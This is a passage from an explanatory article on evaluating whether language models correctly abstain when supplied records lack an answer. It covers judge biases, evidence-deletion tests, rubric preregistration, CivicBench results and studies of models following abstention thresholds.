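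The rates are probably low partly because the tracker document shows the model that material is missing. An ordinary folder might contain no such clue. Tallam recommends that software keep information about access limits close to the answer instead of leaving it in logs.

### How wording sways graders

Language model judges can mark down a correct answer for expressing doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers that people had graded and added phrases such as "very confidently" or "I'm not sure" without changing their content. The judges had a reference answer. This table shows how often four judges accepted correct answers written by GPT-4.

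| Judge | Plain wording | Added certainty | Added doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Adding confident wording didn't raise scores. Three of the judges marked answers down for expressing doubt, two of them heavily, and plainly worded answers generally scored best. GPT-4o also accepted 17.9% of wrong answers when they were worded plainly but only 11.4% when doubt was added. With GPT-4o as the judge, adding doubt to a guess would therefore lower a model's marks, whether the guess is right or wrong. Not all of this is bias, because one of the altered answers begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict grader might reasonably count as an abstention.

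Human graders in the same study were hardly affected, grading 87.3% of answers correctly with plain wording and 87.0% with added doubt. They also had the reference answers, which probably helped. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowdworkers reported more factual errors in unassertive replies than in ordinary ones, while more careful expert annotators found fewer.

Newer judges are less sensitive to assertive wording but still have biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports susceptibility to assertiveness scores of 35.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 9.0 to 11.6 for three other recent models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests for various biases. The median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, no better than GPT-4o, which changed 8.7.

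Formatting can have a large effect on which answer a judge prefers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of five judges preferred the formatted version in 73% to 97% of pairs, while two people preferred it 57% of the time on average. A judge can also be misled even when it has access to the evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checked a database and confirmed that a program had moved all 200 rows, then marked the program as failed because of a false note attributed to an expert.

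Benchmark creators can test their own judge for these weaknesses as *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) does, by adding invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers, or by formatting wrong answers professionally while leaving the right ones plain. A rule like *MARO*'s, that fluency earns no credit, is sensible, but only such a test can show whether the judge follows it.

An explanation can mislead people even when they are looking for errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each person could consult the full article, three relevant paragraphs, or an AI-written explanation of the answer. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

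| Supporting information | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Judged correctly | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 60% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but this hides the errors missed by people who read an AI explanation. They accepted nearly every answer, including more than half of the wrong ones, and felt as sure of their judgments as everyone else. The prompt had told the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that people checking claims looked at the underlying evidence less often when they had a written explanation, though they consulted the evidence when the explanation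 seemed flawed. Human graders should therefore get the relevant passages as well as the model's account of them.

### Deleting the evidence

You can test whether an answer depends on the evidence by deleting the evidence and asking again. For each of their 53 puzzles, Majmudar and Filatova deleted the example with the highest Question Damage Score in one version and, for comparison, a random example in another. The table shows the average share of answers that were exactly right, counting abstentions as wrong.

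| Model | Original puzzle | Random example deleted | Highest-scoring example deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 24.1% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 69.7% | 66.2% |

Accuracy barely fell, and only Gemini's drop after the targeted deletion was statistically significant. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 never abstained on one it had answered in its original form. Gemini abstained on two such puzzles and Claude on 21, but Claude abstained about as often after a random deletion as after a targeted one.

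These averages understate the effect of losing evidence, because most questions in a puzzle don't depend on the deleted example. Majmudar and Filatova therefore also looked at individual puzzles. In 21 of the 53, Gemini scored at least as high on an altered version it had judged unsolvable as on the original, and in seven of those it scored higher. On the Cherokee puzzle its score rose from 70% to 90%.

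Those 21 cases aren't equally good evidence. One is a puzzle on which Gemini scored zero both times, so it isn't evidence of unsupported answers. Each model also attempted each version only once, so some of the improvements may be due to chance. On the Ulwa puzzle, Gemini's score fell from 100% to 60% after losing an example that it had judged unnecessary. The most convincing cases are the Welsh, Swedish and Estonian puzzles, where Gemini got everything right after the targeted deletion, including any questions that needed the missing words.

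A correct answer to a damaged question may still have some support. In the Pali puzzle, two questions need the deleted word *hoti*. One asks for a translation of "rājo gāmassa devo hoti", and the puzzle supplies the words for king, village and god, so a careful solver could work out from the question itself that *hoti* means "is". Gemini scored 88% both before and after the deletion, which is consistent with seven right answers out of eight, so it must have solved at least one of the two damaged questions.

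A more sensitive test would score only the questions whose evidence was removed, and run each one several times with the evidence and several times without it. If a model gets 80% of them right with the evidence and 50% without, the evidence accounts for 30 percentage points, and the other 50 points come from memory, inference or luck. Removing all the data, as in the data-analysis tasks given to Claude Opus 5.5, gives the model less to infer from.

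### Grading support separately from correctness

Deletion requires running the model again, but a grader can instead check each claim in a reply against the passages. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes a competition for systems that search and then write an answer, in which the organisers do this sentence by sentence. A sentence has full support if the passage it cites backs everything in it, partial support if the passage backs only some of it, and no support otherwise. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported, even if it is true.

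Checking each claim in an answer catches invented details that a comparison with the reference answer would miss. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test for models that answer questions about audio, requires its annotators to identify unsupported details even when the main answer is correct. They must also distinguish these details from honest statements of uncertainty and corrections of a false premise.

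Support and correctness need separate marks because neither guarantees the other. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) graded both in 16,800 answers to questions about retail data. A judge checked whether the retrieved evidence backed every claim, without seeing the reference answer.

| | Supported | Not supported |
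|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 42.0% | 0.9% |
| **Incorrect** | 24.7% | 32.4% |

Of the unsupported answers, 2.6% were correct, whereas Joren and colleagues found that models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly from insufficient documents. The two measures aren't quite the same, but the difference is large. A likely reason is that models learn a lot about bands and films in training and very little about a retailer's stock.

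More than a third of the supported answers were wrong. A reply that gives March's figure for April would fall into this group, because the number is in the records but doesn't answer the question. Checking claims also can't reveal a missing document. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) calls an answer "faithful but incomplete" when the evidence supports every statement but the answer omits important facts. If those facts are in a document that the grader can't see either, the answer will pass. Tallam points out that citations can show that a system didn't invent its evidence, but not that it had enough.

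### Should a true but unsupported answer earn credit?

Joren and colleagues make a good case for crediting true answers. They think a model should answer whenever the documents and its own knowledge together are enough. Making it abstain whenever the documents fall short, which they call heavy-handed, would throw away the many answers it gets right. Someone who wants to know which band has more members probably doesn't care whether the answer came from a web page or from training.

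The case against these answers is that the user cannot tell a remembered fact from an invented one. The model's tone is little help. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often (64.0%), but unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time. Tallam wants systems to preserve the difference between what is true and what the available evidence justifies. An auditor has to show where a figure came from, so a correct figure with no source is of little use to them.

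Scores can change a lot depending on whether the grader marks unsupported answers against the truth or counts them all as errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions from insufficient documents and gets 50 right, with 1 point for each correct answer and a penalty of 1 for each error. If the grader marks against the truth, the model scores 0, the same as a model that abstains on every question under the usual rule. If the grader counts every unsupported answer as an error, the model scores −100.

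It seems right for a benchmark about supplied records to refuse credit for correct answers that the records don't support. People supply their own records mostly to get answers that a model couldn't already know, and the retail results suggest that unsupported answers are nearly always wrong in those cases. A benchmark built from public documents that credits answers recalled from training would therefore overstate how well a model will do with a company's private files. A benchmark for a general assistant should credit true answers and score support separately.

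The decision can be easier if the answer includes where it came from. "The documents don't give the year; from memory, it was 1991" is a hedge, but it lets the user see which part to check. A grader can then mark the first half against the documents and the second against the actual year.

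## Fixing the rubric before the answers are seen

Someone who reads the replies before settling the grading rules can bias a benchmark's result. Suppose two models face the same 20 questions that the data cannot answer. Model A says what is missing 8 times, hedges 10 times and invents an answer twice. Model B says what is missing 14 times, hedges once and invents an answer 5 times. A leads by 18 to 15 if hedges count as abstentions, but B leads by 14 to 8 if they count as answers. A grader who prefers A can pick the first rule after seeing the counts, or read A's caveats generously without noticing.

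Labels are open to the same problem. It is sensible to check the questions that strong models fail, because the labels may well be wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image-recognition benchmarks, found that 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models fell on images flagged as mislabelled in one recount. But checking only the failures of favoured models biases the result. Under the reliability score, changing a label from unsupported to supported moves a model that gave the right answer from −*L* to 1, and a model that abstained from 1 to 0. The gap between them shifts by 2 + *L* points, which is 12 points at a penalty of 10. If the strong models all abstained on a question wrongly labelled unsupported, nobody rechecks it, because their abstentions were scored as correct.

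*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses patterns in models' responses to find bad labels, and recommends inspecting the questions with the most disagreement before release. If the check has to come later, the reviewers shouldn't know which model gave which reply, and they should also review a random sample of the other questions.

### Seven decisions to settle first

| Decision | What to write down |
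|---|---|
| Evidence | What the records must contain before they support an answer |
| Label | Whether the question is supported, and the proof |
| Refusals | Which replies count as abstentions, and whether they must say what is missing |
| Points | The score for each class of reply, including hedges and qualified answers |
| Failed replies | The score for an empty, cut-off or badly formatted reply, and the number of reruns allowed |
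| Grader | Who or what grades, what they see, and who settles disagreements |
| Average | Which questions enter each average |

The last three look like housekeeping, but they can change a ranking as much as the points can.

### What the grader needs

A good reference answer may matter more than a powerful judge. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, at three levels of reasoning effort each. All six versions answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, then graded every answer three times, using the official marking guidance where it existed. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the judges explained only 0.2%, so the stronger and more expensive judges gave nearly the same marks as the others.

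Lin then removed parts of the guidance for 12 of the questions and measured the judges' agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers. A value of 1 means that the judges are interchangeable. The correlation was 0.880 with the full guidance and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and average scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The judges could still grade a mathematics question well, presumably because they could solve it themselves.

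For the clinic's question, the official answer would be "the table does not record reasons". A judge can't work that out without seeing the table, so the rubric should include it. But Lin's exam questions all called for an answer, so the study doesn't show that a reference answer is enough to separate a hedge from a qualified answer. No human marked the exams either.

Fixing the criteria seems to help judges apply them. The grading system in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) turns a rubric into a locked specification before judging, and it performed worse without that step. Locking the evidence as well can make judgments worse. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026), a judge extracted evidence from two competing replies and then chose between them using only the extract. Its agreement with human preferences was 4 to 6 percentage points lower than when it did both in one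 step with the replies in view.

The rubric also needs a rule for disagreements between judges. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) used two judges and sent a round of grading to a person if the judges disagreed on more than 25% of it. The rubric should specify what the judge sees, because giving the judge extra notes changed a few scores in *MARO*.

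### Failed replies and undefined scores

Some scores can't be computed for unanswerable questions. For example, a benchmark can't measure how well a system finds the passages that support an answer when no such passages exist. *AbstRAG* (Xu, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on searching within a single document, sets out a policy for these cases.

| Case | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The system retrieves nothing because of a technical failure | Count it as failing to find enough evidence |
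| The benchmark lacks a reference annotation | Leave the question out of every measure that needs one |
| The question is unanswerable | Leave it out of the passage-finding measures, but keep it in answer accuracy, where abstaining is correct |

The policy forbids replacing a missing value with a zero or an average and requires a record of how many questions each score covers.

The policy is sensible, but the paper's own scores don't seem to follow it. One of its datasets has 323 scientific claims, of which 209 have evidence for or against them. On those 209, the system's average score for ranking the right passages highly works out at about 86 out of 100. The published overall score is 55.7, almost exactly what you get by counting the other 114 claims as zeros. The paper defines a different measure so that claims without evidence count as automatic successes. The order of the systems on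 this dataset doesn't change, because they would all get the same zeros, but a score of 56 makes the search look much worse than a score of 86. Writing the policy down achieves little unless the scoring program applies it.

Replies can also fail for odd reasons. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked models to answer surveys as particular people would. When the personality item was "Tell the truth", a Gemma model asked for a phrase to rate instead of giving a rating in 478 of 512 requests. For most estimates, the paper reports a score only if at least 90% of the answers are valid. One analysis also calculated the best and worst results that the missing answers could have produced. Most of the main findings held, but the evidence that richer personal profiles made Mistral's predictions worse became inconclusive.

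### CivicBench

Wu and colleagues went further than most in setting their grading rules before seeing the answers. Their benchmark, CivicBench, has 400 tasks about public service requests in Austin, Boston, Chicago and San Francisco in 2024 and 2025. The tasks draw on records of about 2.5 million requests, along with weather, boundary and population data.

A program first chooses a city, a period and a type of service, and calculates the reference result from the data. It then freezes an *executable contract*, which contains the calculation, the conditions, the expected outcome, the correct values and the scoring method. After freezing the contract, it writes the question in the style of a public official's request. The model gets the question, the required format and 16 data files for the city, but not the contract. Each contract specifies one of three expected outcomes.

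| Outcome | Tasks | What the reply must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 122 | The result |
| Qualified answer | 254 | The supported result and a limit on what it means |
| Refusal | 24 | A gap that the scorer can verify and the finest alternative that the data support |

In one task, an oversight note claims that water and sewer requests changed unevenly across San Francisco. The model has to find the three districts with the highest change between the two years, without attributing the change to a cause. In a refusal task, an official might want hourly counts when the files have only daily ones. The model would have to say that hourly data are missing and offer the daily figures.

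Each task gets a score between 0 and 1, and the main result is the average over all 400 tasks. Missing, malformed and unfinished replies score 0. Wu and colleagues ran nine models in two setups, one with the full history of the model's steps and one with their own memory system. The last column, calculated from the published figures, leaves out unfinished tasks.

| Model | Full history | Memory system | Finished with full history | Full-history score on finished tasks |
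|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.541 | 0.558 | 100% | 0.541 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.383 | 0.459 | 99.5% | 0.384 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.340 | 0.433 | 69.5% | 0.488 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.278 | 0.345 | 94.3% | 0.295 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 0.250 | 0.310 | 99.5% | 0.251 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.164 | 0.201 | 52.3% | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.137 | 0.209 | 99.5% | 0.138 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.109 | 0.160 | 41.5% | 0.263 |
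| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.097 | 0.151 | 37.8% | 0.258 |

How unfinished tasks are treated decides whether Claude Sonnet 5 ranks above or below Kimi, and it moves GLM-5.2 from sixth place to fourth. Both treatments are defensible. A city official who gets no result three times in ten has reason to mark Claude down, while a developer may want to know how good its finished work is, although the tasks it finished may have been the easier ones. If Claude's unfinished tasks could have earned anything from 0 to 1, its score would lie between 0.34 and 0.64, so a researcher who chose the treatment after seeing the answers could have used it to choose the ranking.

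The strict rule for refusals stops a model from scoring well by always refusing. A program that refused every task scored 0.098 overall and no more than 0.20 on any kind of task. Its overall score was still slightly higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's with the full history. A standard reply built from the public instructions, without looking at the data, scored 0.17 and beat four of the nine models in that setup.

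Settling the contracts early didn't guarantee that they were good. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the wording shortcut in their questions, though it may not have helped models much, because they still had to name the gap and find the alternative. DeepSeek and Grok, the two models with published scores for each outcome, scored only 0.07 and 0.05 on the refusal tasks with the full history. GPT-5.6 Terra matched the complete reference on none of the 400 tasks. The reference answers earn full marks, so the contracts can be met, but it would be worth checking whether they require details that are not clear from the questions.

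Fixing the scoring rules in advance does not prevent researchers from tuning a system to the test. Wu and colleagues used the benchmark when choosing the design of their memory system, and they acknowledge that its gains may not carry over to other data.

### A rubric for the clinic's question

The clinic could settle the seven decisions for "What was the commonest reason?" like this:

- **Evidence:** the table must give reasons for enough of the 62 missed appointments to establish which was commonest.
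- **Label:** unsupported. The table's only columns are date, department and attendance, and a second person has checked them.
- **Refusals:** any wording counts, but only a reply that says the table lacks reasons earns the point.
- **Points:** as in the table below, with an error penalty of 1, because the manager can check a doubtful claim cheaply.
- **Failed replies:** one rerun with the same settings, then 0.
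- **Grader:** two judges that see the table's columns, the reference answer and the full reply, but not the model's name. A person settles disagreements.
- **Average:** every question counts, with separate averages for supported and unsupported questions.

The points have to cover supported questions as well, such as how many appointments patients missed in March.

| Reply | Supported question | Unsupported question |
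|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | −1 | −1 |
| Says that the table lacks the information | −1 | 1 |
| Refuses without a reason | 0 | 0 |
| Combines two of these | Average of the two | Average of the two |
| Failed reply | 0 | 0 |

This rubric treats "the table doesn't record that" as a claim that can be right or wrong. As under Gu and colleagues' reward, making that claim has an expected score of 2*u* − 1, where *u* is the probability that the information is missing. The expected score is positive when *u* is above one half, the same threshold as for giving an answer. A program that refuses every question without a reason scores 0. One that always says the table lacks the information would score −60 on a test with 80 supported and 20 unsupported questions, so it can't gain points by repeating the question's wording in a refusal.

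A qualified answer is an exception to the averaging rule. It earns the full point if its additional figures are right and the reply keeps them apart from what the manager asked. These are the scores for the five replies:

| Reply | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Most of the patients forgot." | −1 | The table has no evidence for it |
| "I can't answer that." | 0 | It doesn't say what is missing |
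| "The table doesn't give reasons, but patients usually miss appointments because they forget or have no transport." | 0 | One point for naming the gap, minus one for the speculation |
| "The table doesn't give reasons. It does show 62 missed appointments in March, 31 of them in physiotherapy." | 1 | It names the gap, and both figures are right |
| "Forgetting, with about 40% probability." | −1 | It gives a reason and doesn't mention the gap |

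The last score is the most debatable. The reply does signal doubt, but the manager could mistake the 40% for a figure from the table. If a benchmark asks for probabilities, its designers should instead use something like the Brier score, and choose it in advance too.

CivicBench would also require an answer to offer the most detailed alternative the data can support. That works for time periods, where daily counts are the obvious substitute for hourly ones. The clinic's table has no obvious substitute for reasons, so the rubric allows an answer to include the physiotherapy figure but doesn't require it.

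### Proving that the rubric came first

Other people can rely on a fixed rubric only if they can tell it existed before the replies. There are four common levels of commitment.

| Commitment | What outsiders can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Internal frozen plan | The date in the researchers' own records | That nobody altered the records |
| Hashed file | That the published file matches the hash | When the researchers made the hash |
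| External timestamp | That the file existed by a certain time | That the researchers had no results by then |
| Public preregistration | The plan and its date, on a site the researchers don't control | That the researchers hadn't already tried the test |

For an internal plan, researchers can save the rules in version-control software, which records every change to a file. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a study of rubrics for judges, did this before any evaluation and describes it as self-registration rather than an entry in an outside registry.

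A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file. With the usual method, SHA-256, changing one character of the file changes the code. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark of what models know, hashed its questions, prompts and grader before scoring the test. Publishing a hash also lets benchmark creators commit to questions they want to keep secret. A hash that stays on the researchers' computer is weaker evidence that the file was fixed in advance, because they could change the file and hash it again.

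An outside timestamp can show that the rubric came before the answers. The free service OpenTimestamps anchors a file's hash in a block of the Bitcoin ledger, which proves that the file existed by the time of that block. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used it to timestamp the plan for each step of its research. For three steps, the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, and the paper acknowledges that only its own logs show that those plans came first. Waiting for the block before starting the run would have avoided this doubt. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) adds a signature from a commercial timestamp authority as a second proof.

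Researchers preregister a plan publicly by depositing it in a registry such as OSF or AsPredicted, where the entry can stay private for a while. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered hashes of its files with OSF at four milestones and made them public when the paper appeared.

Preregistration is a weaker safeguard for language models than for experiments on people. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out that preregistration normally works because the data don't exist yet. With a model that has already been released, a researcher can try many prompts and settings before registering the one that gives the desired result. They propose registering the whole procedure and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

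Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where the true answer was known. In one, models had to label peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, as written by a person or by AI. In this task, 73.9% of the combinations of prompt and settings that produced a false finding on one model did not reproduce it on the next. In the other task, the figure was 72.7%. After registering the plan in March 2026, they ran it on the next eligible model, Grok 4.20, and 6 of the 7 combinations that had misled on the previous model no longer did. The method can't help someone who needs to compare existing models, and about a quarter of the false findings carried over. Still, benchmark designers could reasonably base their headline claim on a model that nobody had access to when the rubric was fixed.

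Developers can also tune their models to a test. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an occasional exam with public scoring rules and questions that stay secret until developers have submitted a fixed version of each model.

### Replies that nobody foresaw

Graders using a fixed rubric will eventually find a valid reply that fits none of its classes. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a study in which people wrote criteria for grading model outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to discover their criteria. The paper calls the resulting changes *criteria drift*. For example, two participants first required all the names in a list to be proper nouns, but after seeing the model's outputs they required this of only most of the names.

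Graders' criteria drift partly because the graders are learning and partly because they are getting used to whatever the models write. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes among its participants but does not establish how much each cause contributed. Getting used to the answers is a danger when comparing models, because the criteria can drift towards the style of whichever model the graders read first.

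Researchers can work out most of the rubric before freezing it, using practice questions that don't enter the final test. *Know2Guess* settled its prompts and grading this way. If a problem turns up later, researchers can add a dated amendment and keep the original score alongside the new one. For example, a model might ask the clinic's manager, "Is there another file with the reasons?", but the rubric has no class for questions. An amendment could count this question as naming the gap, since it implies that this table has no reasons. The log should include the reply that prompted the change and whether the graders already knew the models' scores, and the new rule must apply to every model's replies.

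The best time for an amendment is before anyone has seen the results. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of conflicts between documents and a model's memory, found a flaw in its measurements on earlier tests. It wrote an amendment for the next test before reading any of that test's answers or scores, and kept every original measure. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, amended its plan once after an outside review, before calculating any of the statistics that would test its hypotheses. It lists all later deviations.

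An amendment doesn't help when people disagree about how much credit a hedge deserves. The benchmark's designers can then publish the result under several rules, provided they name the rules beforehand. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026), a test of memory systems for AI agents, had registered a rule for when a finding counts as robust, which involved repeating the test with a second model. Its first author also graded the disputed answers without knowing which system had written them. The paper reports 81% agreement with the judge under a strict reading of those grades and 79% under a lenient one.

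Here are the two models from the start, with their 20 replies graded by the clinic's rubric and two variants of it:

| Points for a hedge | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as for naming the gap | 16 | 10 |
| 0, the average | 6 | 9 |
| −1, as for an invention | −4 | 8 |

Model A wins only if a hedge earns full credit. Changing the credit for a hedge barely affects Model B's total, because Model B hedged only once. A reader who thinks hedges mislead people can choose B with some confidence, and one who finds them helpful can choose A, but the benchmark results don't justify naming an overall winner.

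## Telling the model how it will be scored

CivicBench fixed its scoring rules in advance but didn't show them to the models, so they weren't told the penalty for a wrong answer. Telling models the rules helps only if they adjust their answers accordingly. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, several large models adjusted somewhat and small ones hardly at all, though a single line offering abstention as a reply drastically changed the small models' behaviour.

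### The wording of an open rubric

Kalai and colleagues add a short instruction in brackets after each question. For a threshold of 75%, it is "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", followed by a note that abstaining counts as 75% correct. For a threshold of zero, they tell the model never to abstain and to make its best guess. In their earlier preprint, they stated an error penalty in points instead.

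A benchmark about supplied data has to explain its scoring rules in the prompt, not just give a number. Under the clinic's rubric, a model earns a point for correctly reporting that the table lacks the information and nothing for a bare refusal. The model can't take this into account unless the prompt includes it. The prompt also has to specify whether the grader will mark the answer against the table or against the patients' actual reasons.

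### What obeying a threshold requires

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) calls a model compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being correct is above the stated threshold. For compliance to help, the model must be able to abstain, because a model that always answers can't act on any threshold. It must also compare the threshold with its probability of being correct, rather than read "90%" as a general call for caution. Finally, it needs a usable estimate of that probability. A model that is 95% sure of everything will answer every question at a threshold of 90%, however often it is wrong.

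Testers can't see the probability a model assigns to its answer, but Moon derives two checks that don't need it. If a model complies with the threshold and its probabilities stay the same when the threshold changes, raising the threshold can't increase its coverage. The model also can't decline a question at a threshold of 50% and then answer it at 90%. Failing either check is evidence against compliance, but passing both proves little because a model that always abstains also passes.

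### One line against the whole range of thresholds

Moon tested 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The test used 1,000 short factual questions, half from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects.

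On 500 of these questions, Moon varied the stated threshold and whether the prompt included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

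At a threshold of 75%, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise it.

Moon also tested eight other open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Four of them abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line present, so their abstention had room to rise. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% still increased it by at most 3.4 points, so a lack of room above 93% can't fully explain the threshold's small effect.

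Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At the 75% threshold, stating the rule as a 3-point penalty gave 24% abstention, and two paraphrases of the rule gave 35% and 10%. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention to 9%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" if unsure, with no threshold, raised it to 55%. A benchmark that used only one of these wordings could therefore report an abstention rate as low as 9% or as high as 55%.

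Individual decisions were often inconsistent as well. Without the "I abstain" line, on an average of 13.5% of questions, the models switched from abstaining back to answering as the threshold rose. For the final version of OLMo 3, the figure was 40%. Moon notes that stating a threshold might change a model's beliefs, or that some decisions may be close to arbitrary. Either way, a user couldn't rely on the threshold to control when a model answered.

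Abstaining on nearly every question when the line is present may be reasonable. The final OLMo 3 model consistently declined 483 of the 500 questions, and when Moon made it answer them, it got only 32% right. At any threshold above 32%, abstaining on all of them scores better than answering all of them. But Moon's later tests showed that the models could have picked out a good share of questions worth answering.

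These are small models, and every question has a known answer, so the study tests whether models hold back on facts they may not know, not whether they notice that a set of records lacks the answer. Its warning still applies to tests with unsupported questions. Suppose a model abstains on 91% of questions whether or not the data support an answer. Its abstention recall would be 91%, which looks excellent, but its false refusal rate would also be 91%.

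### Supplying the probability

A model might fail to follow the threshold because it cannot estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. To separate this problem from a failure to apply the threshold, Moon showed each model its earlier answers to 50 of the questions, stated the probability that each answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The stated probabilities ran from 20% to 95%. The model only had to compare the stated probability with the threshold.

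At a stated probability of 60%, 70%, 80% or 85%, a compliant model gives the answer under a 50% threshold and abstains under a 90% one. At 20%, 40% or 95%, it does the same thing under both. Let *g*(*c*, *t*) be the probability that the model gives its answer when the stated probability is *c* and the threshold is *t*. Moon's measure of responsiveness is

average of *g*(*c*, 50%) − *g*(*c*, 90%) over *c* = 60, 70, 80, 85
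minus the same average over *c* = 20, 40, 95.

A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The measure is strict, because a model with the right thresholds but a gradual response would also score well below 1. Even so, the final OLMo 3 model was equally likely to give or withhold its answer at a stated probability of 55% when the threshold was 50%, and at 68% when the threshold was 90%. Its effective threshold therefore rose by 13 points instead of 40.

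The models did better when Moon asked them only to imagine a quiz question with a candidate answer, instead of giving them a real question. The average rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the supplied probability, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate the comparison for those models.

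Among the larger models, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 with a set of only 20 real questions. Yet when they answered questions normally, their abstention rates rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively, between the 50% and 90% thresholds. A model that can compare two numbers evidently won't necessarily do so when it has to supply one of them itself.

### Abstentions that a keyword rule would miss

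Moon's main grader was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which Moon checked unusually thoroughly. Moon and a separate instance of Claude labelled 300 replies without knowing which model had written them, and Moon settled the disagreements. The table shows how often three graders matched the settled labels. The keyword rule counts a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains a phrase such as "I don't know", and otherwise looks for the reference answer.

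| Grader | 240 randomly chosen replies | 60 replies on which Qwen3-30B and the keyword rule disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| Keyword rule | 83.8% | 10.0% |

The keyword rule did badly because many replies abstained without announcing it. With the 75% rule and no "I abstain" line, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence, and the judge classed another 7.7% as abstentions without such a declaration. Nearly all abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were undeclared, so under the keyword rule these models would have appeared to almost never abstain.

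The choice of grader also affected Moon's evidence on self-knowledge. The models' stated confidence was nearly useless, since eight of the 12 checkpoints claimed at least 90% confidence in at least 93% of their answers. A better signal was the probability a model gave to the letter for "True" when asked whether its answer was true. Moon compared the models' decisions about whether to answer with this signal and with a similar one taken before they answered. On average, the models declined more correct answers than they would have if they had used the first signal to abstain equally often, but the gap varied greatly between checkpoints. On the four checkpoints where both graders could be used, the gap for the second signal went from about zero with the judge to 0.17 with the keyword rule. Moon treats these comparisons as a lesson about measurement, which seems right.

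### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply a threshold, a program can. Moon had each model answer every question and then kept only the answers whose probability of "True" was high enough. The raw probabilities were badly inflated, so Moon first *recalibrated* them, using graded answers to replace each raw value with the accuracy that models achieved at that value.

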